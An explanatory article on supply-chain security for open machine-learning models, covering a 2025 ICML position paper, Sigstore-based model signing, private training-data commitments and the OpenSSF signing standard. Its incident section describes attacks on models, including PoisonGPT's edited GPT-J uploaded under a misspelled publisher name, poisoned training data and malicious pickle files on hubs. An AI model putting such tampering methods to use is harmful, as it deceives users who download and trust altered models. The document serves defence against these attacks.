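# Signing and provenance for open machine learning models: the 2025 supply chain position paper and its adoption

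## Attacks on open models and the signing tools that existed before 2025

An open model is a machine learning model whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. Publishers usually release open models through a model hub, a site that stores and distributes them, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or NVIDIA's NGC catalog. Open models carry a risk similar to that of open-source software, which developers build largely from packages that strangers wrote. Anyone who can alter a component along the supply chain, the route from maker to user, can reach every system that includes it.

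In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argued that attackers were already exploiting this route. They proposed that publishers sign their models and commit cryptographically to their training data. Both proposals build on a decade of attacks and fixes elsewhere in computing.

### From training data to download

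*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes how a model is made and distributed. Developers collect data, remove duplicates, add labels and convert formats. They choose a training framework, a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow that runs the computation on specialised chips. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers take somebody else's pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They save the result as files, sometimes make a quantized copy (one with lower-precision weights, for smaller machines), and upload it to a hub. A consumer then downloads the model and runs it, or fine-tunes it again and publishes the result, which lengthens the supply chain.

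Each stage has a counterpart in ordinary software. Training code corresponds to source code, training data to the outside packages a program depends on, the training run to the build that turns source code into a finished program, and the hub to a package registry. In the slides for their talk, Meiklejohn and colleagues mark eight points of attack along this route. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change to the training code, break into the repository that holds it, or have the model trained from a modified copy. Further along, the attacker can compromise a dependency, the training process or the hub, upload a modified model, or get a consumer to use a bad one.

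An expert can take a suspicious program apart and work out what it does, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights, and testing covers only a small fraction of possible inputs. A consumer who wants to trust a model therefore has to rely on knowing where it came from.

Models on hubs are usually documented by a model card, the publisher's own account of a model's intended uses, evaluations and risks. Nothing ties the card's statements to the files beside it. If a publisher writes that a model was trained only on licensed text, the reader cannot check the claim, and even an honest publisher may prefer to keep the training data private. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, notes that hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended and provide no way to trace it back to its creator. Impostors can also copy an honest card.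 In a 2026 advisory quoted by longform.social, the security firm HiddenLayer described a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that reproduced the real card almost word for word and contained malware that stole login credentials.

### Documented attacks along the route

Academic researchers have studied poisoned training data at length. The incidents that Meiklejohn and colleagues collected show that the rest of the supply chain is also vulnerable to attack.

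In December 2022, an attack targeted a dependency of PyTorch. The project's nightly builds, which are experimental versions with the newest code, relied on a small package named torchtriton. Someone uploaded a malicious package of the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python packages, and the standard installer fetched that copy instead of the real one. According to PyTorch (2022), anyone who used that installer to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. When a program loaded it, the package collected system details and private files, including the folder where developers keep their remote-login keys, and sent them to an outside server. The attack did not affect stable releases of PyTorch. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader later denied any malicious intent and said the data was gone. The attack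 reached machines used to build models, and an intruder could go on to reach the models from there.

Meiklejohn and colleagues cite one documented case of interference with a real training run. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern worked on the company's advertising technology team, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Rogelberg (2024) gave a damage figure of $10 million in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*. ByteDance denied that losses exceeded that sum and, according to Digital Watch, said the interference had not affected its commercial operations or large language models. Most of the public evidence is the company's own account, so the case shows that an insider can disrupt training but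 doesn't establish how much harm was done.

In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, written for the firm Lasso Security, Lanyado (2023) reported finding 1,681 valid Hugging Face access tokens that developers had left in public code on Hugging Face and GitHub. An access token is a string of characters that lets a program act on a user's behalf. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tokens belonging to 655 users allowed writing as well as reading, and 77 of those users could write to an organisation's repositories. Anyone holding such tokens could have replaced Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom or EleutherAI's Pythia, all with millions of downloads, under the publishers' real names. Lanyado's team demonstrated this access by creating an empty repository named "test" inside Meta's account. Many of the organisations revoked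 their tokens on the day they were told. Lanyado reported no case of anyone else using the tokens, but a consumer at the time could not have distinguished a replaced model from the original by looking at its page.

In *PoisonGPT* (July 2023), Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, tested whether a doctored model would attract notice. They took GPT-J-6B, an open language model by the research group EleutherAI, and altered a single fact so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen is a weak test for this purpose because it does not ask about history, but the result illustrates how little a general benchmark reveals about a narrow edit. According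 to the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, though it did not mention the false fact. Mithril was about to launch a product for tracing models when it made the experiment public, and Hugging Face then disabled the repository.

In 2024 the security company JFrog reported actual malware on the hub in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. Some model file formats, notably Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. JFrog counted about 100 models with harmful payloads, including one that gave a remote party control of the user's computer. However, it also found that most of the seemingly malicious payloads came from researchers and bug hunters. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones "unsafe", but still let people download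 them.

Protect AI, another security firm, reported the same year in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that accounts on Hugging Face were posing as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and others, and that several of them hosted models with malicious code. A model under the name of the retailer Alshaya copied settings from the user's computer, which often include passwords for other services, and sent them to an outside server. Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge, but people easily overlook a missing badge, and the badge doesn't appear at all when a program downloads a model automatically. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks later showed that outsiders could re-register the exact names of deleted or transferred models, SecurityWeek reported. The company's Unit 42 team concluded that a model's name alone is not enough reason to trust it.

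### Hashes, signatures and the burden of keys

Cryptographic hashes have long offered a partial defense. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. A consumer who knows the right hash can therefore check a download, but an attacker who controls the hub can replace the hash along with the model. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes the limit for software packages. A recorded hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with.

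A digital signature closes part of that gap. The publisher holds a private key and a public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature over the model's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the file. An attacker who swaps the file cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key.

The difficulty is managing the keys. Under PGP, a signing and encryption scheme from the 1990s, and its free version GPG, publishers have to create a key, guard it for years, replace it periodically and announce when it has leaked. Consumers have to find out which public key belongs to whom. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with GPG, but under 2% of models used the feature, according to the two studies from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the low use to the work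 of managing keys and to slower uploads.

PyPI had the same problem on a larger scale. It let authors attach PGP signatures to their packages, but few did, and users could not verify a significant portion of the signatures that existed. The maintainers removed support in 2023. Packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, have PGP signatures because the registry requires them, which suggests that developers will do the extra work when signing is mandatory. Even then, someone who steals a long-lived key can sign anything with it until somebody notices.

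### Public logs, from DigiNotar to Sigstore

The idea that made signing easier came from the web. When a browser opens a secure site, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular domain. An attacker with a wrongly issued certificate can impersonate a site and read its visitors' traffic. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates authorities issue in transparency logs, which are public records to which operators can only add entries. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

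Certificate Transparency makes a bad certificate visible, and the authority that issued it cannot deny doing so because the certificate carries its signature. It does not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and a log entry does not mean that a certificate is good. The protection works only if domain owners, or someone acting for them, check the log.

A log of this kind needs a way to prove that an entry is present without sending everyone the whole record. Merkle trees provide it. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. Take four entries a, b, c and d, a hash function H, and the sign ‖ for joining two values end to end:

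root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

To prove that c is in the tree, the operator supplies only H(d) and H(H(a) ‖ H(b)). The checker hashes c, combines the hash with these two values in order, and compares the result with the root. The size of this inclusion proof grows logarithmically with the number of entries, from about 20 hashes for a million entries to about 30 for a billion. A related proof shows that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged, which lets outsiders catch an operator who deletes or rewrites entries.

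In 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, opening backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the creation of Sigstore, an open-source signing service with a public log, to this attack. The connection is looser than in the DigiNotar case, because a logged signature alone would have made the malicious update look legitimate. The intruders had compromised a build server, and a company ordinarily signs whatever its build server produces. The attack drew attention to software integrity in general, and Sigstore addressed part of that problem by letting users check who released a file and whether anyone changed it afterwards.

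### How a Sigstore signature works

Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. Signing takes a few seconds and runs as follows.

1. **Login token.** The publisher logs in with an approved provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token through OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. The token vouches for an account name, so a stranger cannot sign under that name without getting into the account.
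2. **Temporary key.** The publisher's computer creates a fresh key pair and signs the account name with the private key, to show that it really holds that key. Because the key serves for one signing session, there is nothing to store for years and little for a thief to take later.
3. **Fulcio certificate.** Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the temporary public key to the OIDC identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes. Consumers thereby learn whose key it is without having to find it themselves, and the short life removes the need to announce revoked certificates.
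4. **Signature.** The publisher signs the file's hash. Any later change to the file, whether by the hub or by an intruder, makes the check fail.
5. **Rekor entry.** The publisher sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. If a thief signs with a stolen account, the theft leaves a public trace that the account's owner can find.
6. **Inclusion proof.** Rekor returns a Merkle proof that the entry is in the log. The publisher packs it with the signature and certificate into a bundle and posts the bundle next to the file. A signature that somebody kept out of the public record would lack this proof.
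7. **Offline verification.** The consumer recomputes the hash, checks the signature and certificate, compares the identity with the one expected, and checks the inclusion proof. None of this requires contact with Sigstore, so an outage there does not block the check. The certificate has usually expired by then; what counts is that it was valid at the time of signing.

Two of these protections depend on people. The log exposes a misused account only if publishers check it for signatures they did not make. Consumers have to know which identity to expect, because an impostor can validly sign a bad model with their own account, and the check will then correctly show that account's name.

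Like Sigstore, Sigsum keeps a public log, but its users manage their own keys. The Notary Project, which mainly serves software containers, requires key management and has no transparency log. SCITT, a framework under development at an internet standards body, combines identities with a log as Sigstore does, but it prescribes one signature format, and its developers said it was not yet ready for production.

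### Google's proposals for models, 2023 and 2024

Sigstore does not solve the SolarWinds problem, in which a file is already compromised when its publisher signs it. For that, software engineers turned to provenance attestations, which are signed statements of what a file was made from and how. In one widely used system, in-toto, every build step produces a signed record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checker can then follow an unbroken chain of records from source code to finished program. A project can also require two independent builders to produce identical output, so that an intruder would have to compromise both.

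SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, groups such practices into increasingly strict levels. It grew out of an internal Google system that kept any single employee from putting unapproved code into production. Google published SLSA in 2021 and soon handed it to OpenSSF.

In October 2023 Google proposed applying Sigstore and SLSA to machine learning. Its security team treated a training run as a build and training data as a dependency, and concluded that the existing software tools would also work for models. Trainers would sign a model right after training it, frameworks would sign models when saving them and verify them when loading them, and hubs would put a badge on signed models. Signatures would reveal if a hub, or an intruder in it, had swapped one model for another. SLSA provenance would help detect tampering that signatures miss, such as changes to the training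 code or interference with the training run. It would also show which models to retrain if a framework turned out to have a flaw.

Google's team expected signatures to make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a doctored model would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. The claim holds best for a doctored file published under the real publisher's name. A valid signature from the misspelled "EleuterAI" account would help only consumers who checked whether the signer was the real EleutherAI, and it could be traced only to the login account the impostor had used.

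The 2024 white paper, whose authors include Meiklejohn and Mihai Maruseac of the later position paper, recommended that consumers of open models treat the publisher as untrusted and verify signatures themselves in case the hub is compromised. It distinguished the trainer of a model from the account that uploads it, because someone could alter the files in between. Google's signing library could therefore also sign checkpoints, the copies saved during a long training run. This option was off by default because signing such large files caused delays.

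SLSA was harder to apply to models than signing. Its stricter levels require provenance to be generated in an environment that the person who starts the build doesn't control. Software companies can do this with a standard build service, and according to the 2023 proposal, such services could already handle small models that need no specialised chips. But large training runs take a long time, use several systems, and often include improvised steps or data that engineers add midway. Comparing two independent builds is also impractical, because randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, as Huynh and Hardouin point out. Google was exploring whether it could instead reconstruct provenance from its data access logs.

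Chaudhuri and colleagues also left open how much detail provenance should include about training data. A dataset's name is easy to record. A record of every example would let a trainer determine whether a particular text or image was used to train the model, but it would be larger and take more work to produce.

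## What the 2025 position paper proposes and what it measured

Sarah Meiklejohn, Hayden Blauzvern, Mihai Maruseac, Spencer Schrock, Laurent Simon and Ilia Shumailov released their paper in May 2025, and ICML published it in July under the title *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that tools built for open-source software can reduce the supply-chain risks of open models, and they propose two first steps. Publishers would sign their models with Sigstore. They would also publish a training-data commitment, a short value that binds them to a dataset without revealing it, so that they can later prove whether a given item is in the dataset.

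The paper also considers three objections: machine learning may have more urgent problems, its tools may be too unstable to build security on, and the solutions may add too much overhead. The incidents described above partly answer the first objection, because they show that the danger is real, though not that it outranks other problems. The signing tool partly answers the second, because it works on the saved files and does not depend on the framework or file format. On the third, measurements show that signing a model and committing to a dataset both add little overhead, but proving that the trainer used that dataset adds a lot.

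The 2025 position paper proposes Sigstore mainly because publishers don't have to manage keys, as they do with Sigsum and the Notary Project. SCITT, the closest alternative, was not yet ready for production.

### Signing a directory of weights

A model on a hub is often a directory with many files, and the signature has to cover all of them, so the signing tool reduces the directory to a single hash. It processes subdirectories and files in alphabetical order of their full paths so that the publisher and consumer compute the same hash. If a model is saved as one file, the tool hashes only that file.

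Weight files can be very large, and a standard hash function such as SHA-256 has to work through a file from beginning to end. The tool offers a faster method. It cuts a large file into chunks C1 to Cn, hashes each chunk, joins the results and hashes them again:

H( H(C1) ‖ H(C2) ‖ … ‖ H(Cn) )

The default chunk size is 1 GB, so a 2.5 GB file is split into three chunks. Several processors can work on different chunks at once. A change anywhere in the file changes one chunk's hash and therefore the final value.

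The publisher then follows the usual Sigstore steps (login, temporary key, certificate, signature, log entry) and stores the resulting bundle next to the model, in a file called model.sig if the model is a directory. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs make signing the default for uploads. Publishers already log in to the hub to upload a model, so the hub could act as the login provider that confirms their identity to Sigstore. It could also verify each bundle first and show users a "verified" label, while leaving the bundle available for anyone to recheck. Meiklejohn and colleagues worked with Kaggle staff on building signing into that hub.

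### What signing costs

The authors timed the tool on three machines. The figures below are averages over five runs with the chunked method on the most powerful machine, which had 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. The sizes include every file in a model's repository, and the last column is the size divided by the hashing time.

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (s) | Total with signing (s) | Hashing speed (GB/s) |
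|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 29 |
| gemma-7b | 48 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 28 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157.3 | 158.0 | 1.7 |
| falcon-180B | 334 | 266.0 | 266.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,940.6 | 1,941.2 | 1.2 |

Signing adds about half a second, mostly for the call to Sigstore's log, and stays under a second at every model size. That is a third of the total time for the smallest model and negligible for the largest, where nearly all the time goes into hashing.

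Hashing speed falls from 16 GB per second for gemma-2b to 1.2 GB per second for Llama-3.1-405B, and the drop occurs when models no longer fit in the machine's memory. Linux keeps recently used file data in spare memory, so the tool could read much of a smaller model from there. A model of more than 240 GB does not fit, so the tool has to read from the slower disk. The fast figures therefore describe files already in memory, and hashing even a small model from a slow disk will take longer than the table shows. The smallest model is slower than the next two, probably because 14 GB yields too few chunks to occupy 128 processors.

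Even the slow hashing times are short compared with the time it takes to save or download such files. Hashing a 1 TB test file took 800 seconds on the same machine, which added 19% to the 4,151 seconds needed to save it. The consumer has to repeat the hashing, but the rest of the verification happens offline and takes only about 6 milliseconds. Verifying Llama-3.1-405B would take roughly half an hour on a machine like this one, while downloading it at one gigabit per second would take about five hours. Signing the large models never needed more than 685 MB of memory. The time and memory required were already a weak reason not to sign, though later researchers have looked for faster ways to hash.

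### Three attacks on a signed model

Suppose an intruder breaks into a hub and replaces a weight file. The altered directory no longer matches the signed hash, so the consumer's computer rejects the model. The intruder could also remove the bundle or replace it with one signed from another account. The consumer notices this only if they require a signature and know whose it should be. Under those two conditions, signing works as promised here, and the consumer does not need to trust the hub. However, an older version that the publisher signed would still pass, even if the publisher had since withdrawn it because of a flaw.

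The scheme is weaker against a thief who has broken into the publisher's account. If the hub is also the login provider, the same account is used to upload and sign models. The thief can upload a malicious model, obtain a valid certificate in the publisher's name and sign the model, and every check will succeed. Only somebody watching the public log would notice, and consumers who download the model before the alarm get no warning. A separate login provider would make the attack harder, because the thief would have to break into two accounts. An intruder who controlled a hub that provides logins could also use it to falsely confirm any user's identity. Using the hub as the login provider makes signing easier for publishers but gives up some protection against a compromised hub, which was one of the main reasons to sign.

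An impostor with a look-alike name, such as the misspelled "EleuterAI", can validly sign models from their own account without stealing anything. A consumer who has set the software to accept only the real EleutherAI's identity is safe, but one who just looks for a "verified" label may be worse off than before, because the impostor's model would have the label too. A hub can reduce this risk by showing the signer's identity beside the label, though the reader still has to notice the misspelling.

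In all three cases the consumer is checking the origin of the files. A valid signature gives no information about how the model behaves. As with the SolarWinds update, a publisher who has not noticed poisoned training data will sign the model in good faith, and it will pass every check. In the slides for their talk, Meiklejohn and colleagues describe signing as providing "a basic notion of integrity". The plain-language summary of *Position* on the conference website goes too far when it presents signing as a way to show where a model's training data came from. The paper addresses that problem separately, in its second proposal.

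### Committing to training data without revealing it

A model publisher may want to prove that a novel was not in the training data, or that a safety dataset was, while keeping the rest of the data private. An ordinary Merkle tree, like the one in Sigstore's log, can prove that an item is present. But proving that an item is absent requires a known order, and showing the item's neighbours in that order reveals information about them. Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this by adapting SEEMless, a design for public directories of encryption keys. WhatsApp uses a related system.

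The main tool is a verifiable random function (VRF), which turns an item into a number that looks random to everyone except the holder of a secret key. The keyholder can prove that the number is correct for that item, but cannot produce a valid proof for any other number.

The VRF in the paper works in a mathematical group, which here means a set of numbers that one can multiply and raise to powers, but in which nobody knows a practical way to work back from a result to the exponent. Let g be a fixed member of the group. The trainer picks a secret number k and publishes K = g^k. H1 is a hash function whose outputs lie in the group, and the VRF's output for an item x is

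y = H1(x)^k

To prove that y is correct without revealing k, the trainer picks a random number r and uses a second hash function, H2, to compute

s = H2( x, g^r, H1(x)^r ) and t = r − k·s

The checker receives s and t, and accepts if

s = H2( x, g^t · K^s, H1(x)^t · y^s )

If y is correct, the secret k cancels out. The term g^t · K^s equals g^(r − ks) · g^(ks), which is g^r, and likewise H1(x)^t · y^s equals H1(x)^r. If the trainer had computed y with an exponent other than k, the second term would not equal H1(x)^r and the check would fail.

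With this function, the trainer builds the commitment in four steps.

1. **Position.** The trainer applies the VRF to each item and hashes the output. The result is the item's position in the tree. Outsiders cannot compute it, so they cannot look up a suspected item themselves.
2. **Hidden entry.** The trainer hashes the item together with a fresh random value. Without the random value, anyone who saw the entry could test a guess by hashing a candidate text.
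3. **Tree.** The trainer places each hidden entry at its position and hashes upwards to a single root. Each parent's hash also covers the digits that lead to its two children, which makes proofs of absence possible.
4. **Publication.** The trainer publishes the root and the VRF's public key, for example in a bill of materials that lists a model's ingredients, and keeps everything else private.

Take a trainer with three articles, A, B and C, and positions of three binary digits. (Real positions are so long that two items practically never share one.) The VRF sends A to 010, B to 011 and C to 110. Write a, b and c for the hashes at those places. A and B both begin with 01, so they share a parent n, and the root joins n to c:

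n = H( 01 ‖ a ‖ b ‖ 0 ‖ 1 )

root = H( n ‖ c ‖ 01 ‖ 110 )

A checker asks whether B is in the data. The trainer gives B's position, 011, with a VRF proof that B belongs there, and supplies a, b, c and the digits. The checker recomputes n and then the root. If the root matches the published one, there is an entry at B's position, so B is in the set. The checker sees hashes for A and C but learns nothing about the articles behind them.

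Someone else asks about an article X, and the VRF puts X at 100. The trainer proves that position and supplies n, c and the digits 01 and 110. The checker recomputes the root and sees that the tree has only two branches, one beginning with 01 and one leading to 110. Position 100 lies on neither, so X is not in the set. A trainer who wanted to deny having B would need either a false VRF proof that sends B to an empty place, or a different tree with the same root, and both are infeasible. (The pseudocode in the paper's first version has the two checks swapped, so that an answer of "absent" leads to the check for presence. The sense is as described here.)

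The proofs apply only to exact items. If the trainer removed the line breaks from a novel or cut it into pages before committing, the original text would have a different position, and the trainer could correctly prove that it was absent. Anyone relying on such a proof in a copyright dispute would first need to know how the trainer prepared and divided the data. An item can also be an entire dataset, in which case outsiders can ask about the dataset but not about the texts within it.

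The authors measured running time using existing code from Parakeet, a directory system developed for WhatsApp. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, or about a microsecond per entry. Proving or checking a single item took tens of microseconds even at that size. Larger sets did not fit in memory. The authors expect that disk storage would allow billions of entries, but they did not test it. The measured range easily covers well-known research datasets such as CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, and fine-tuning, where somebody might add a few hundred images to teach a model a visual style. A person who fine-tunes a model could prove that they added no copyrighted images and leave others to scrutinize the original model.

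### Linking the commitment to the training run

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their scheme shows that the committed data is the data used to train the model, and that the proofs become meaningful only once someone can establish this. A trainer could use a pirated book, leave it out of the commitment, and then validly prove that the commitment does not contain it. They suggest proofs of training or trusted hardware as solutions, but leave both to future work. Proofs of training take extra computing time, and trusted hardware requires trusting its maker.

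The term "proof of training data" comes from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their protocol the trainer gives a verifier the training data in order, the code, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier then exploits the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they compute

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

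where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In experiments with the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, M was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on d. Items that the trainer listed but skipped lack this peak. The verifier can also rerun a few suspicious stretches of training. All this can cost as little as 1.3% of the computation of the original run.

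The method's low overhead comes with two drawbacks. The verifier sees all the data and the weights, so the method would suit a regulator but not the general public. The checks are also heuristic. Choi and colleagues call it nearly certain that an efficient verifier will miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items, so the method is unsuitable for detecting a single pirated book.

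Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the memorisation test does not reliably catch data that a trainer has secretly added. Their own system records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, then replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. With this system, training a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long. If a trainer slips undeclared data into n updates, the chance that none of them is replayed is 0.99^n, which is 99% for one update and about 5% for 300. The system is therefore much better at detecting poisoning on a substantial scale than a single stray text. Its practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify this program,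 which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine.

Zero-knowledge proofs require neither assumption. They let anyone verify that a computation ran as described without revealing the private data used in it, but they are extremely slow to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes of proving for each training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, and consider proving the full training of a large language model impractical with current techniques. They instead prove how well a finished model scores on test texts that an auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. This takes about two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the operations they measured, but it does not show which data the trainer used.

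Proving fine-tuning is closer to being feasible. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needs two to four minutes to prove a single step of low-rank fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step, so a run of 1,000 steps would need between one and a half and three days of proving. A publisher might accept that for a small model with a contested dataset, but is unlikely to accept it routinely.

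Trusted hardware avoids most of this computation. The chip isolates a program from the owner of the machine, encrypts its data and signs a statement of which software it loaded. Such a program could compute the commitment from the same data it feeds into training. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and in 2025 it looked prohibitive. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and that GPT-2-XL still took three times as long even with tuned settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of only 10 to 13% on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers. The two studies divided the work among the GPUs differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

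If the newer result holds more widely, trusted hardware is the most affordable way to close the gap for models of any size. However, Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they tested only one machine, while the largest models train on many at once. They also assumed the hardware was secure. A consumer who accepts such a commitment has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the trainer's claims about the data.

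## The OpenSSF signing standard and who uses it, 2025 to 2026

Working software for the signing half of the position paper existed before the paper came out, in a Sigstore project called model-signing, a Python library with a command-line tool. Two of the paper's authors, Maruseac and Schrock, made most of the changes in version 0.3.0, the main test release before the stable one, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

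Version 1.0 followed on 4 April 2025. An OpenSSF working group, led by Maruseac at Google with engineers from NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, had developed it over the previous year. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) promised support for models of any format or size and for several kinds of signing key. On 25 June the group published the signature format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that developers could write other tools that produce and read the same files. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) called the standard "ready for adoption today".

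The first stable version had a serious fault. Its command-line tool could report success and return a success code after a verification had failed, so an automated pipeline that relied on the code would have let an altered model through. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. Version 1.1.0 added support for keys held in hardware devices, private copies of Sigstore and the BLAKE3 hash function. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, fixed an error in 1.1.0 and was still the newest version in May 2026. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classes the package as "Alpha", although the developers have promised a stable interface since 1.0.

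### Inside a signature file

An OMS signature is a text file, usually named model.sig, that sits beside the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers, one inside the other. In simplified form, the file for a small model looks like this:

```
Sigstore bundle
    verification material (certificate, log entry, inclusion proof)
    envelope
        signed statement
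            config.json         hash
            model.safetensors   hash
            tokenizer.json      hash
            annotations         (optional)
        signature over the statement
```

The innermost layer is the manifest, a list of the model's files with the hash of each. It uses the in-toto format, which software builders also use for their signed build records. Separate hashes let a consumer check only the files they need, which helps when a hub offers one model in several file formats. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives this as one reason to list the files individually.

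The middle layer is an envelope that holds the manifest and a single signature over all of it, which ties the files together. If publishers signed every file separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and each file would still pass verification.

The outer layer is the Sigstore bundle, which adds the material needed to verify the signature. A Sigstore signature needs a certificate and log entry, while the other kinds need only a public key or a chain of certificates. The file has the same structure in every case, so one tool can read them all.

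OMS also reserves an optional annotations field for facts about the model. The group hoped to record training data sources, model version and hardware in the signature file. In June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues marked the field "future support coming". The manual for version 1.1.1 also describes signed model cards as a future idea.

The signature is a separate file so that signing doesn't have to be built into every model format, including the new ones that keep appearing. CoSAI also considered existing standards for software inventories and media provenance, but judged that they did more than a model signature needs. It recommended OMS in its guide, but the recommendation was hardly independent, since Maruseac and an NVIDIA employee were among the editors.

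### What the consumer has to supply

To verify a Sigstore signature, the consumer gives the tool the model's directory, the signature file, the identity they expect and the login provider that confirms that identity. The library has no default identity because only the consumer can decide whom to trust, and they must learn the right identity from somewhere other than the signature file. For signatures made with a bare key or a private certificate, the consumer replaces the identity and login provider with the publisher's public key or a root certificate they trust, respectively.

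The tool first checks the manifest's signature, then hashes the files on the consumer's disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user signs IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model, deletes its configuration file and runs the check again, which fails with the message "Signature mismatch". A changed weight file would cause the same failure.

An extra file normally makes the check fail too. Since version 1.1.0, consumers can set the tool to ignore files that aren't in the manifest. This is convenient if other software has left files in the directory, but an intruder could then add a file with malicious code without making the check fail, and the program that loads the model might run it.

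Publishers can also leave files out of the signature, and the tool skips Git's own files by default. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer ignored, and the verifier skips them automatically. Anyone who can write to the repository can then change an ignored file without causing a verification error, so a successful check covers only the files in the manifest.

### Signatures without a public log

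The position paper proposed signing with Sigstore. OMS accepts Sigstore signatures, but also bare keys, self-signed certificates and certificates from a company's own authority. These three alternatives can show that the files are intact and that the holder of a particular key signed them, but they don't require an entry in a public log.

Without the log, publishers have no public place to look for signatures they did not make. Someone with a stolen key could sign a malicious model and send it to a single victim, and nobody else would have a record of it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* makes a similar point about a rogue employee who signs models in the company's name.

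Google recommended Sigstore as the default when version 1.0 came out, partly because the public log is supposed to guarantee that every user gets exactly the same model. This overstates the protection, because a publisher could sign and log two different versions and give them to different people. Both would pass verification, and the log would only make the second version discoverable.

Companies still have reasons to use their own keys. Many already run a certificate system with rules about who may sign and hardware that protects the keys, and OMS lets them keep it. A public log also reveals when a company signs something and under which account, and the company may not want to disclose this for internal models. As a compromise, a company can run a private copy of Sigstore, which gives its staff temporary keys and a log that outsiders can't inspect without the company's permission.

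### Who signs, and with which keys

The largest deployments have moved away from the public log or never used it.

| Deployment | What carries a signature | Kind of key | Public log | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalog, since March 2025 | Every model NVIDIA publishes there | NVIDIA's own key and certificate | Not part of the check | The consumer |
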